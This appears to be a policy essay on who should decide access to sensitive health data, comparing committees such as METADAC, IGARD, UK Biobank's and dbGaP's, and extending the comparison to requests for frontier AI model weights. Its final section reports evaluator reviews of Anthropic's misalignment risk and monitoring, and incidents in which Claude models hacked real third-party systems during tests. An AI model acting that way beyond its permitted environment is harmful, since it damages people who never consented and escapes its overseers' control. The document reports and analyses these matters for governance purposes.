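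METADAC, the data access committee for five long-running British studies, shows that data holders can let outsiders decide who gets access. Its members approve or refuse requests for the studies' most sensitive data and samples. Representatives of the studies attend as observers and explain what data the studies have and where the data are weak. METADAC also hears appeals for a sixth study, TwinsUK, whereas applicants to UK Biobank cannot appeal to anyone outside the charity.

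Murtagh and colleagues studied the committee during its three-year pilot. One of them observed 16 meetings and four policy workshops between June 2016 and October 2017, and also interviewed nine applicants and 18 insiders, including members, funders and study representatives. They identify three features as the foundation of responsible sharing: independence and transparency, a mix of disciplines, and decisions centred on participants.

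The best evidence for independence concerns Understanding Society, a large study of British households that had, out of caution, restricted international access to its genetic data. METADAC, an outside committee, helped to open up the data because it also handled studies with no such restriction. Understanding Society's directors could point to those studies to reassure their stakeholders that wider access was safe.

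Applications and approvals also rose two and a half times over METADAC's first 24 months. The paper reporting this partly credits the committee, which told applicants about similar studies. Demand may have been growing anyway, since half of the committee members surveyed by Lawson and colleagues reported a rise in requests over time.

METADAC is a single case, and much of the evidence about it comes from insiders. Murtagh chaired the committee, and the co-authors include its deputy chair and the head of its technical review team. They knew the committee's work well but were poorly placed to notice if it added little. Only nine of the 31 applicants they invited agreed to an interview, and those who declined may have had a worse experience.

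A project can also use another organisation's committee. UK10K, a British genome sequencing project, used one that the Wellcome Trust already ran. According to *‘Pop-Up’ Governance*, this committee was experienced and had no stake in whether an application succeeded. It was independent of the researchers, much as NIH's committees are, although Wellcome's own principles called for sharing the data.

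The main objection to letting outsiders decide is that the data holder bears the legal consequences, but this justifies only a right for the holder to refuse. NHS England could keep the power to turn down a project that AGD supports and give up the power to release data against AGD's advice.

If such a rule required AGD to confirm that staff had met its conditions, it might have caught the Cardiff application, which went forward with one of AGD's comments apparently unanswered. But more cases would then come back to AGD, which meets once a week.

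### What committee members say about their work

Most data access committees are less formal than AGD or METADAC. *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual members as research compliance officers, researchers and sometimes data security specialists. It is based on interviews with 17 committee members in seven countries, mainly about automating reviews. One member expected their institution to give the committee more capacity only after "something bad happening".

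In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 12 of the 35 respondents said their committee had no terms of reference, and 25 said committee work was not part of their job description. Five said the chair ultimately decides. In committees like these, formal independence may matter less than whether members have the time and standing to object. The survey includes no figures on lay members.

*Genomic data sharing* (Shabani, 2016) summarises interviews with 20 committee members and experts. They thought controlled access was necessary for public trust, but they were unsure how to handle sensitive topics such as ancestry, because they did not see themselves as ethics committees. They also doubted that anyone could properly check whether researchers kept to their agreements, but did not want heavier oversight, because very few had reported a violation.

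That is weak support for light oversight, because the interviewees were partly judging a system they ran themselves, and a committee that cannot check on researchers will rarely learn of violations.

These studies also overlap, because Rahimzadeh and colleagues drew interviewees from respondents to the earlier survey and both teams recruited from a working group that three of the authors led. The findings are more likely to reflect the views of people interested in improving committees than of those who give the work little thought.

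### UK Biobank's review of itself

After the breach, UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee of five people to investigate. All five already had roles in the charity's governance, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026).

- Bernard Taylor, who chaired it, also chairs the charity's Audit and Risk Committee and its Information Governance Committee.
- Sir Michael Ferguson chairs the Access Committee.
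- Nicola Perrin chairs the Ethics Advisory Committee.
- Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former government science adviser on national security, is an external member of the Information Governance Committee.
- Sir Adrian Smith, a former president of the Royal Society, is another external member of that committee.

Jonathan Sellors, the charity's general counsel and data protection officer, was the secretary. Taylor and Ferguson interviewed him and six other executives, all on one day, along with two participants whom the charity's head of participant engagement had identified.

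The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Finkelstein and Smith brought experience from outside the charity, and an independent risk expert sat in on the interviews and wrote a separate commentary. The committee could question any member of staff and hire its own advisers. People who knew the systems could also work fast, and the board received the report less than six weeks after commissioning the review. UK Biobank published a 55-page report, although the terms of reference called only for summary conclusions.

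The report also states that UK Biobank was too slow to police how researchers used the data, that executives told the board too late and that participants waited too long for news. The expert added that staff were overstretched and some had to cover more than one role.

But the committee was harder on the executives than on its own members' work. It concluded that the crisis procedures "worked well", apart from slow reporting to the board. Three of the five reviewers belonged to the Information Governance Committee, which had put those procedures in place.

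The report also reproduces a timetable for the output check from board papers of September 2025. Seven months before the breach, the board had therefore received a plan to run the platform without a full check until 2027. The Oversight Committee did not say whether the board should have limited access in the meantime. It also did not judge the approval of the projects involved, although it recommended a review of the access procedures. The expert's commentary covers detection, the response, communication and risk, but not access decisions. The report does not name the expert, so readers cannot check for earlier ties to the charity.

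UK Biobank's review suggests that a data holder can investigate its staff and systems reasonably well, but is much less able to judge its own board's decisions. An outside chair and secretary would probably have caused little delay. The government and the bodies that supply health records later provided a firmer check by withholding approval for the platform to reopen.

### Public bodies in Europe and Britain

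The European Health Data Space, a recently adopted EU regulation, takes more of the decision away from data holders by having public bodies issue permits to researchers who want to use health data. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes that under the regulation researchers will also routinely work in secure environments, use anonymised data wherever possible, and have to justify any request for more identifiable data. The same standards apply across the system, so they do not depend on one charity's procurement timetable.

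A permit body has less reason than a data holder to protect a collection's reputation or maximise its use. It may still share the government's aims, as NIH's committees do, and ministers may want research to attract investment.

Britain is planning a Health Data Research Service, with £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome, to give researchers a simpler route to data in secure environments. PHG Foundation also wants the service to set consistent requirements for data holders. A single route could spare researchers from applying to several committees, but a bad decision would have wider effects, so who can refuse a request matters at least as much as how fast the service is.

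HDR UK proposes independent accreditation for Britain's roughly 100 secure data environments. At present, each organisation largely decides its own basic protections. Scotland already has arrangements for accrediting its environments, and a 2024 review of British health data recommended wider accreditation. An accreditor could have refused to approve UK Biobank's platform without an output check. But it would not decide which projects deserve access, so an access committee would still have to do that.

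Moving decisions to a public body does not necessarily give the public a say in them. In March 2025, the National Data Guardian's advisers discussed the role of the Office for National Statistics' Research Accreditation Panel in access to health data. According to the minutes, the panel had no lay members (National Data Guardian, 2025). The statistics office had suggested adding people with health expertise. It also judged projects by a broader idea of public good than NHS England, which looks for benefits to health and care. Lay members might be especially useful in weighing an economic benefit against a health benefit, because no profession has special authority there.

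### Representing the people in the data

Supporters of lay membership say lay members represent the people at risk, ask questions that experts miss and make decisions more acceptable to the public. The claim about representation is the hardest to defend if taken literally. METADAC has two members who are participants in long-running studies, but Murtagh and colleagues accept that two people cannot represent tens of thousands.

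METADAC includes study participants as members because they know what it is like to be in such a study. It chose them from studies it does not oversee, partly to avoid conflicts of interest and partly so that nobody would treat them as delegates. During the pilot, these members also had research careers in the social sciences, so they may have found the meetings easier than most participants would.

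Choosing lay members is a wider problem. Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021) warn in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* that small groups tend to favour people who are well connected, well informed or experienced in similar roles. *Setting up a Governance Framework for Secondary Use of Routine Health Data* describes a Dutch nursing-home registry that gave a patients' organisation a place on its access committee. But the registry required every committee member to be familiar with conducting research, a condition few nursing-home residents could meet.

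Some British projects have tried to recruit more widely. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, which provides linked data from long-running studies, advertised on social media and in newsletters for a public panel to review access requests. *A public panel reviews applications and questions applicants* (Campbell, Whitehorn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisation appointed six people and that the panel includes carers, study participants and people with disabilities or long-term conditions. *Citizen Panel* (Garbovan and Flaig, 2024) describes a pilot by the same organisation that planned to start with 15 to 20 people and include communities that long-running studies often miss.

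Milne and colleagues note that participants can speak about the risks of using their own data, but their interests may not match the public's. People at risk also do not always want more caution. Many patients with rare diseases campaign for wider sharing of genetic and clinical data because research on their condition depends on it, so adding a patient to a committee may make its decisions less strict.

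### Questions that experts miss

A predecessor to METADAC had no participant members, so it repeatedly discussed what participants might think of a request but could only guess. According to Murtagh and colleagues, when a participant member of METADAC is uneasy about an application, the whole committee may examine it more closely. Participant members also check each applicant's plain-language summary, and inadequate descriptions of the research are the main reason METADAC asks applicants to revise.

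Experts can be sensitive to participants' expectations too. The 1958 Birth Cohort, one of METADAC's studies, does not allow research on the genetics of intelligence, sexuality or criminality. The consent material did not mention these exclusions, but the nurses who took samples had heard about them in training. An earlier committee reasoned that some nurses had probably told participants, and METADAC still honours the restriction.

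Iqbal, Moniz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the implementation of a data trust committee*, evaluated a London hospital committee where patients and staff jointly decide requests for anonymous patient data. They interviewed eight members, three people who helped run the committee and two researchers who had applied to it. When a company was involved, members asked who would own the data and any resulting intellectual property. One member thought researchers had begun to choose their words more carefully and show more respect for the data.

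The same committee sometimes lacked the expertise to approve an application, and patients relied on clinicians to explain medical terms. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that lay members should not have to judge a project's technical quality. This is sensible but hard to apply, because judging whether a project's benefits justify its risks requires some idea of whether the project could work.

Research on other committees suggests that support matters as much as background. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reviews studies of American ethics boards. The 28 non-scientists on NIH's own 14 boards said they contributed to decisions and colleagues listened to them, but at academic medical centres, non-scientists and members from outside the institution felt ill prepared and not respected. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome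 selection*, an observational study of committees that write clinical guidelines, found that lay members could contribute, with difficulty, even to choosing which health outcomes to measure.

METADAC offers briefings before meetings and informal discussions afterwards, because a 90-minute meeting leaves little time for explanation. NIH evidently thought non-scientists were useful on its ethics boards, but the committees that decide dbGaP requests have no lay seats.

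### Acceptance, and the missing comparison

Deliberative studies, in which members of the public hear from experts before discussing a policy, give some evidence of what people would accept. In British Columbia, 25 people spent two weekends designing rules for a biobank. Milne and colleagues report a strong consensus that the biobank needed a governing body independent of funders and researchers, but less agreement on who should sit on it. The exercise is therefore clearer evidence for independence than for any particular number of lay seats.

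*Patients' and Publics' Preferences for Data-Intensive Health Research Governance* is a survey in which 921 people rated the importance of public involvement in judging requests for health data. About 39% called it fairly important and 21% extremely important. About 72% gave one of those two ratings to public involvement in choices about consent and information. More than a fifth of respondents had already taken part in activities such as review committees, probably a higher share than in the general population, so the survey may overstate support.

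People can want public involvement without trusting a decision more because of it. A member of the London hospital committee told Iqbal and colleagues that serving on it had increased their own confidence in how the hospital used data. Patients who never attend a meeting may not feel the same, particularly if they don't know the committee exists.

Lay membership can also be a token gesture. Michigan's public collection of newborn blood samples has a community board that meets twice a year to advise on research uses, but Milne and colleagues found little reporting on what difference it makes. The Mayo Clinic's biobank has a 20-member community board whose advice is not binding either. But that board has a direct part in decisions because its two co-chairs, one of them a community member whom the board elects, also vote on the biobank's access committee.

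NHS England has a separate panel of patient representatives and health organisations. According to NHS England's *Health and social care data public panel*, the panel helps to plan public engagement and comments on major data programmes. This could improve what patients learn about their data, but it can't replace lay members who examine requests.

The share of lay seats varies widely. NHS research ethics committees have up to 18 members, a third of them lay, according to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*. Lay people hold two of AGD's 12 seats and none on UK Biobank's Access Committee, as listed in June 2026. A single lay member can raise a question but may find it hard to press the point when everyone else is a specialist.

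None of these studies measured whether lay members change which requests a committee approves. Murtagh and colleagues write that decisions made with participant members have different outcomes, but they did not compare them with decisions on the same requests by a committee without such members. Iqbal and colleagues call for quantitative research on their committee's effects. Ethics committees have been studied more, though much of that research concerns other questions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on ethics review, of which 45 analysed who sat on the boards and only seven studied research participants.

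UK Biobank's ban on insurers comes close to an example of lay influence, but other people besides participants also pressed for it, so nobody can tell how much the participants' advice mattered.

A fairer test would be to give the same past applications to several panels, some with lay members and some without, and compare their decisions, reasons and the conditions they set. The applications should include contentious cases, such as the insurers' projects, because the panels would probably agree on routine requests.

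## Decision records, consistency and delay

To run such a test, researchers would need past applications, the decisions on them and the reasons for those decisions. NHS England comes closest to publishing these, in its advisers' minutes and its register of data releases. UK Biobank publishes a list of approved projects. NIH names approved researchers and releases totals.

### Two companies and a total

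In December 2022 NHS England's predecessor, NHS Digital, asked its advisory group, IGARD, about Archus, a consultancy that wanted six years of hospital records for the whole of England. Archus planned to compare NHS organisations and to use the data in the software that it used to write reports for clients. According to IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 1 December 2022* (2022), Archus's track record was in infrastructure and it had never handled NHS Digital's data. When IGARD asked how staff had vetted the company, they answered that they had done only the usual security checks.

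IGARD deferred the request. It wanted evidence that Archus had analysts with experience of health data, and a reason the company couldn't manage with one region or a subset of the records. It also wanted the marketing text and client list taken out of the section that NHS Digital would copy into its public register. It advised staff not to use a precedent to approve the application, because a new company with no track record was a risk.

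UK Biobank's list includes Flying Troika, the two-person AI company that medConfidential traced to a house in California. An outsider could use the company's name to find its website, which advertised offices in 13 cities and misspelled Edinburgh and Miami. But they could not learn whether UK Biobank's staff had looked at the website or had any doubts. Both cases raise the question of whether an unfamiliar company is fit to hold medical data, but only the NHS record shows what staff did about it, and they did very little.

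NIH publishes counts of decisions. Its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* gives a July 2018 total of 42,292 approvals, and another NIH page lists approvals and disapprovals by committee. Readers can use such counts to see whether one committee refuses more often than another, but only the applicant receives the reason for each refusal.

| What an outsider can learn | NHS England's minutes | UK Biobank's project list | NIH's counts by committee |
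|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Yes, case by case | No | No |
| Refusals | Yes, if the case reached the advisers | No | Numbers only |
| Conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Dissent | Yes, if the dissenter asks | No | No |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes, with the group's ruling on each | No | No |
| Whether the data holder followed advice | Sometimes, from later checks | No | Does not apply, because the committees decide |

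The last row was easier to fill in under IGARD. At the same meeting, IGARD supported a request from IQVIA, a health data company, to keep hospital records for another year, on condition that IQVIA justify the extension and set out a plan for deleting the records. IGARD's chair would check IQVIA's response between meetings. Under AGD, staff usually make that check, as they did with the Cardiff application.

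Minutes also cover only what reaches the advisers. In the Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) from 13 March, an independent member was surprised that some of NHS England's data fell outside the group's remit, which could leave the public uninformed. NHS England had not yet mapped which parts of the organisation released what data. However, for requests approved under a precedent, which the group never discusses, staff planned to record what evidence they had considered and why the precedent applied.

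A list of projects has one advantage over minutes because readers can count the entries. medConfidential turned UK Biobank's list into a spreadsheet and found in May 2024 that at least seven of the 20 latest projects were at Chinese institutions. It also found large gaps in the application numbers. The missing numbers might belong to refused or withdrawn applications, or might reflect how the system assigns numbers. UK Biobank could settle this by publishing an outcome for every number.

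### What a refusal rate can show

NIH's totals do not yield a refusal rate. The 2018 figure counts only approvals, and NIH (2026) reports an average of 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 investigators without separating approvals from refusals. UK Biobank approves 99% of data-only requests, which implies that it refuses about 1%.

Counts of refusals would still need careful reading, because NIH tells rejected applicants to make changes and resubmit. Suppose a committee approves 180 requests in a year and disapproves 20, a refusal rate of 10%. If 15 of the 20 are corrected, resubmitted and counted among the 180 approvals, only five of 185 projects have failed, or under 3%. Some of the 15 may have been refused only because they gave a personal email address for their IT director.

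The IGARD meeting illustrates how little a reader can learn about a committee's work from a table of approvals and refusals. Of the first six applications on the agenda, IGARD recommended approving three, supported IQVIA's with a condition, deferred Archus's, gave early advice on another and refused none. But it asked for 16 amendments to the four applications it supported, including one to explain a cancer study in plain language.

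At another committee, a low refusal rate could mean that members approve requests with little scrutiny. It could also mean that staff return weak applications before members see them, or that applicants know the rules and don't request data they can't have. The last explanation is quite likely at dbGaP, where the data use limitations are public.

Different data would help separate these explanations. If staff screening is the reason, most failed applications should drop out before they reach the committee. To check this, the data holder would need to publish how many requests staff return and how many applicants withdraw. If the reason is that applicants know the rules, first-time applicants should fail more often than repeat applicants. NIH could publish some of this data with little extra work, because its system already gives each request a status, such as "Rejected" or "Rev. Requested".

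Weak scrutiny is harder to detect from routine statistics. One check would be to have a second panel review a sample of approved requests without knowing the first decision. Another would be to submit unannounced test applications with known faults, such as a purpose that participants' consent rules out. A committee that catches these faults is reviewing requests properly, even if it has not refused a genuine request all year.

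### How long applicants wait

UK Biobank's 24-week wait in 2018 ran from application to data release, but NCBI's two-week average for dbGaP covered only the committee's review. The total wait for dbGaP applicants is much longer. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, asked 80 users how long it took to complete their first application and receive the data. Thirty said under three months, and another 30 said three to four months.

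The two dbGaP figures are compatible because the survey's figure also includes time spent on paperwork, university approval and any ethics review. Of the 80 users, 43 reported a full or expedited ethics review. People who had applied more than once gave similar answers for their latest request, so inexperience was probably not the main cause of the delay. If committee review takes about two weeks of a three-month process, faster committees would help applicants only a little.

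The NHS England minutes give some dates but no fair average for waiting times. Our Future Health wanted to raise the number of people it could invite from 3 million to 12 million. Staff told IGARD about the urgent request on 17 November 2022, and IGARD supported it two weeks later. In the meantime, the deputy SIRO was willing to allow 5 million on his own authority, provided the application came to the advisers before the end of the year. A typical applicant may wait far longer, and the entry does not give the date Our Future Health applied.

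An average can also hide large differences between committees. In comments collected by NIH (2017), Manish Gala of Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that several dbGaP committees decided requests in one to three business days, while one at the National Cancer Institute was taking two months, even for renewals. Its charter committed it to 21 business days. Gala suggested giving applicants temporary access while they waited. That would defeat much of the purpose of review at dbGaP, because users can download the data and a later refusal would not recover the copies.

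Others complained about effort more than time. Russ Altman of Stanford called dbGaP a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out, and said that requests discouraged students and postdoctoral fellows. Haixu Tang of Indiana University found the first application acceptable but the yearly renewal "a bit painful", because it involved the university's administration. Heping Zhang of Yale wanted fewer committees, particularly for researchers who continued to use several datasets. People who volunteer comments probably have stronger complaints than most users, but these are specific enough to act on.

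NIH has acted on some of them. According to NHGRI, investigators can now get most of the datasets open to general research, 96 at one count, through a single request. NIH's new application system lets collaborators at other universities join the main application instead of submitting identical ones, and investigators whose projects haven't changed can file a simpler renewal. NIH estimates from simulations that an investigator needs 45 minutes to complete a first application and the signing official needs 30 minutes to review it. These estimates don't include the time a request spends waiting in a queue.

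Some delays have nothing to do with access committees because they occur before anyone can request the data. David Auble of the University of Virginia told NIH that registering and submitting a study's data had taken over a year.

### Software that matches requests to consent

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, has built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to do the narrowest part of a committee's job, checking whether a proposed project fits the limits on a dataset's use. DUOS relies on the Data Use Ontology, a vocabulary of 18 terms from an international alliance that sets standards for genomic data. Five of the terms describe permitted uses and 13 add conditions.

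Someone tags the dataset with the terms that match its consent form, the researcher tags the request in the same way, and DUOS compares the two. The vocabulary classes health research as a kind of general research, so a request tagged for health research matches a dataset open to general research, but a request for general research does not match a dataset limited to health research. DUOS can suggest a decision to the committee or make the decision itself, and the Broad uses it to make suggestions.

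In the first published trial, reported in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021), the team could express 118 of 123 data use limitations (96%) and all 52 research proposals in the standard terms. The program's decisions agreed with the committee's in every case. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, report 51 matches out of 51, apparently from the same trial. Australian BioCommons' *dac management* reports over 90% agreement in testing and warns that users of DUOS depend heavily on the Broad to run and improve it.

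These are encouraging results from a small sample. A program that disagreed with the committee on one request in 20 would still have about a 7% chance of matching it 51 times in a row. At dbGaP's current volume, that rate would mean about 220 disagreements a year. UK Biobank approves 99% of requests, so a program that approved everything would agree with it 99% of the time and be useless as a safeguard. A convincing trial would therefore include many requests that the committee had refused.

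A larger study by Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, tested the vocabulary but not the program's decisions. They translated 3,575 dbGaP limitations by hand and found that 93% fitted the standard. The rate was 98% for the National Cancer Institute's datasets but 87% for NHGRI's. Most of the 112 that did not fit at all named an area of research, such as ageing, or a loose group of disorders instead of a single disease.

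In that study, about 5% of the limitations were inconclusive at first, and the team asked five experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, to settle them. This gives some idea of how often people find a limitation hard to interpret, but it doesn't measure how often two committees would disagree about the same request. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues call inconsistent decisions between committees a growing concern, but the DUOS trial compared software with one committee. It is hard to judge a program's score without knowing how often human committees agree with each other. A program that matched a committee perfectly would also repeat any mistakes the committee made.

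Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues plan to automate the review of requests for the least restricted datasets first, starting with those available for general research. This is the safest place to begin, and it would give reviewers more time for difficult requests. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues would still have people decide on applicants without institutional credentials and projects that could harm a community. Members of the Broad team, who had a stake in the system's success, co-wrote both papers.

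Speed may be a weaker argument for automation than it looked in 2021. The researchers who ran the trial found that dbGaP requests had grown exponentially since 2006 and thought manual review could not keep up. But in 2026 NIH cut its estimate from ten requests per investigator a year to four, though a change in how researchers bundle their requests might explain part of the fall. The DUOS pilot also addresses a delay outside the committee. Its "Library Card" lets a university authorise a researcher in advance to apply for controlled data, which should save the university's signing official work on each request. NHGRI said in December 2023 that four NIH committees had tested DUOS to varying extents, but it gave no rates of agreement.

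Committee members seem to want better records more than faster reviews. In Lawson and colleagues' survey, 86% named record keeping and auditability as a benefit of software, 71% named consistency and 63% named shorter processing times.

### Whether to publish reasons

One case in the IGARD minutes is a strong argument for publishing reasons. University College London wanted to use birth records to find families for a study of babies, then have researchers visit them at home unless the parents opted out. IGARD feared that women who had just given birth would feel pressured to take part, or would mistake the researcher for a health visitor. The draft letter to parents said that IGARD had given special approval for the contact. IGARD put on record, "quite firmly", that it did not support the approach and had not reviewed it before that day. Because the minutes are public, a parent or another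 review body could check the letter's claim.

Published reasons also let outsiders check for consistency. Three of the applicants at that meeting (a large national programme, a hospital and a university) had limited their studies to adults, and IGARD asked each of them to justify it. Future applicants can also see the question and answer it in advance.

Producing minutes takes a modest amount of time. One IGARD meeting produced 22 pages of them, which staff had to draft and members had to check. In 2025 AGD reported that a trial of working together on application summaries had added to preparation time without clear benefits, but that trial concerned documents for the meeting, not minutes. Publishing minutes need not delay a decision, because NHS England's staff start work on the advice the day after the meeting and AGD approves the minutes about a week later.

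Members might also speak less freely if they expect their words to be published. The NHS minutes reduce this risk by attributing most views to the group, but readers then often can't tell whether an objection came from one member or all of them. The AGD member who was surprised by the limits of the group's remit is identified only as "an AGD independent member". Anonymity may matter more to the NHS England staff who sit on AGD, since they would be criticising their own employer.

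Publishing decision records can also harm applicants. Anyone can read that IGARD doubted whether Archus had the right experience, even if the company later answered every point. Detailed reasons could also teach a dishonest applicant what to write. This matters little when reviewers are deciding whether a project fits a consent form, because honest applicants need the same information. When reviewers are judging whether to trust an applicant, the risk is more serious, and they may have to keep some of those checks private.

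The minutes show that published reasons help outsiders find errors, but they don't show that committees decide better when they know they will publish. The case for publishing is still stronger than the case against, provided that harder requests get more detailed reasons. For a routine match between a project and a consent form, the reason could be just the standard terms for each, which software such as DUOS can record automatically. Members could then spend their time writing reasons for refusals, deferrals and requests that divided them.

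## How a request for model weights differs from a request for health data

A researcher who wants genetic data from dbGaP can read the rules and apply. An outsider who wants to study a frontier model that its developer keeps private generally needs an agreement with the developer, which decides whom to admit. The developer can let researchers use the model through its own servers, release the model only to selected partners, or let an evaluator or a government institute test it. None of these routes requires the developer to hand over the weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so those models don't need an access committee.

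### How evaluators get access

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their developers deploy them, and its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on that testing. METR, a private nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, publishes the terms of much of its work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In September 2026, METR (2026) described its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through an API, which let it send requests to the model on the company's servers. METR could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, but API access leaves the weights with the developer. METR worked unpaid and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

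In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access." Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

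Anthropic can let six people work in its offices without giving up control of the weights, but it would have to give up that control to let a university team take a copy and retrain the model on its own machines. METR is in roughly the position of an applicant, but there is no committee between it and Anthropic, which chooses the applicant and sets the terms.

### What METR saw and the public did not

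In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the private version and reviewed it for METR. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assesses the claim that, as of July, misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. Examples found only in the private version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

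A second gap concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

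The table shows what METR could use in three pieces of work, and how much control Anthropic had over what it published.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Information from Anthropic and ten business days of API access | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The private risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
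| Assessment of research speed, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had much more evidence in November than in October, and Anthropic redacted much more of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it themselves. This is a loss because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it, and other experts might have read it differently.

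Deep access does not always end this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

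METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate (METR, 2026). It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". So Gyges's point about independence of mind looks too strong, but the point about authority holds. The government's guidance says NHS England should have an advisory group, whereas METR's place inside Anthropic depends on the company continuing to agree to it.

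### What a committee would have to judge

A dbGaP committee starts from a data use limitation based on the consent forms participants signed. Nobody has signed anything comparable for a model, so somebody would have to write the criteria for weights from scratch, including, for example, whether a researcher may test how far a model can help with building a weapon. UK Biobank's requirement that research be health-related and in the public interest is a closer parallel to such criteria, and the dispute over insurers showed how differently people can interpret it.

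Misuse of a model can harm anyone, whereas misuse of health data mainly harms the people in the dataset, their relatives and the groups they belong to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into third parties' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Unlike people who join a health study, the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part and had no way to withdraw.

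Those tests also show why a committee could not refuse every request that involves dangerous behaviour. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models. Removing safeguards for such tests is standard practice, because a test with them on would not show what a model can do without them. A dbGaP applicant who proposed to identify participants would be breaching the agreement, but an applicant who proposes to remove a model's safety training may be doing the research that justifies access. The committee would have to examine closely where the model will run, what it can connect to and who will monitor it.

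Monitoring a model's activity is difficult even for its developer. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three of the four incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while assembling material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. A university with its own copy of the weights would produce its own transcripts, and the developer could search only those the university shared.

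Theft would also have different consequences. Someone who steals a file of hospital diagnoses learns what is in it, whereas someone who steals weights can use the model for any task it is capable of, retrain it and make more copies. UK Biobank can limit the damage from a bad project by supplying fewer items of data, but half of a model's weights would be useless to most researchers, so the choice is closer to all or nothing. A developer could offer a smaller or older model instead, if the research question allowed it. The risk from stolen weights also falls somewhat over time, because they give their holder less of an advantage once equally capable models are freely available, while a diagnosis can stay sensitive for life.

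The data holder also has a more direct stake in the findings, because a study of Claude produces findings about Anthropic's own product, whereas a study of UK Biobank data usually produces findings about disease. A company could turn away researchers who are likely to embarrass it, or admit friendly ones, without giving that as the reason. Its legitimate secrets make this harder to detect. Anthropic withholds some information because malicious people could use it, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Keeping such details from competitors may make the world safer, but it also protects the company's lead, and an outsider who sees only a redaction cannot tell which reason mattered more.

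Finally, a weights committee would probably have few cases. NIH receives thousands of requests a year, but only a handful of companies hold frontier models, and few outside teams have the skill and computing power to study one directly. A committee would build precedents slowly, and its refusal rate would mean little. It would also struggle to find experts with no connection to the applicant or the developer. UK Biobank's members leave the room for applications from their own institutions. If a weights committee extended that rule to every friendship or former job, it might have nobody left who understood the proposal.

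### Where the two kinds of request are alike

Neither a data holder nor a developer can take back a copy once someone else has it. Anyone who saved leaked weights before a website removed them would still have them, and the same is true of the UK Biobank files that researchers posted online.

It is hard to verify in either case that the recipient keeps to the approved purpose. UK Biobank has found researchers using data for a different health project from the approved one, for work that was not health research, and for side projects that were legitimate in their own country but forbidden by the contract. Verification is harder for weights because the same retraining method can be used for a safety study or a commercial product. UK Biobank compares published papers with the approved plan, but this check misses any misuse that never produces a paper.

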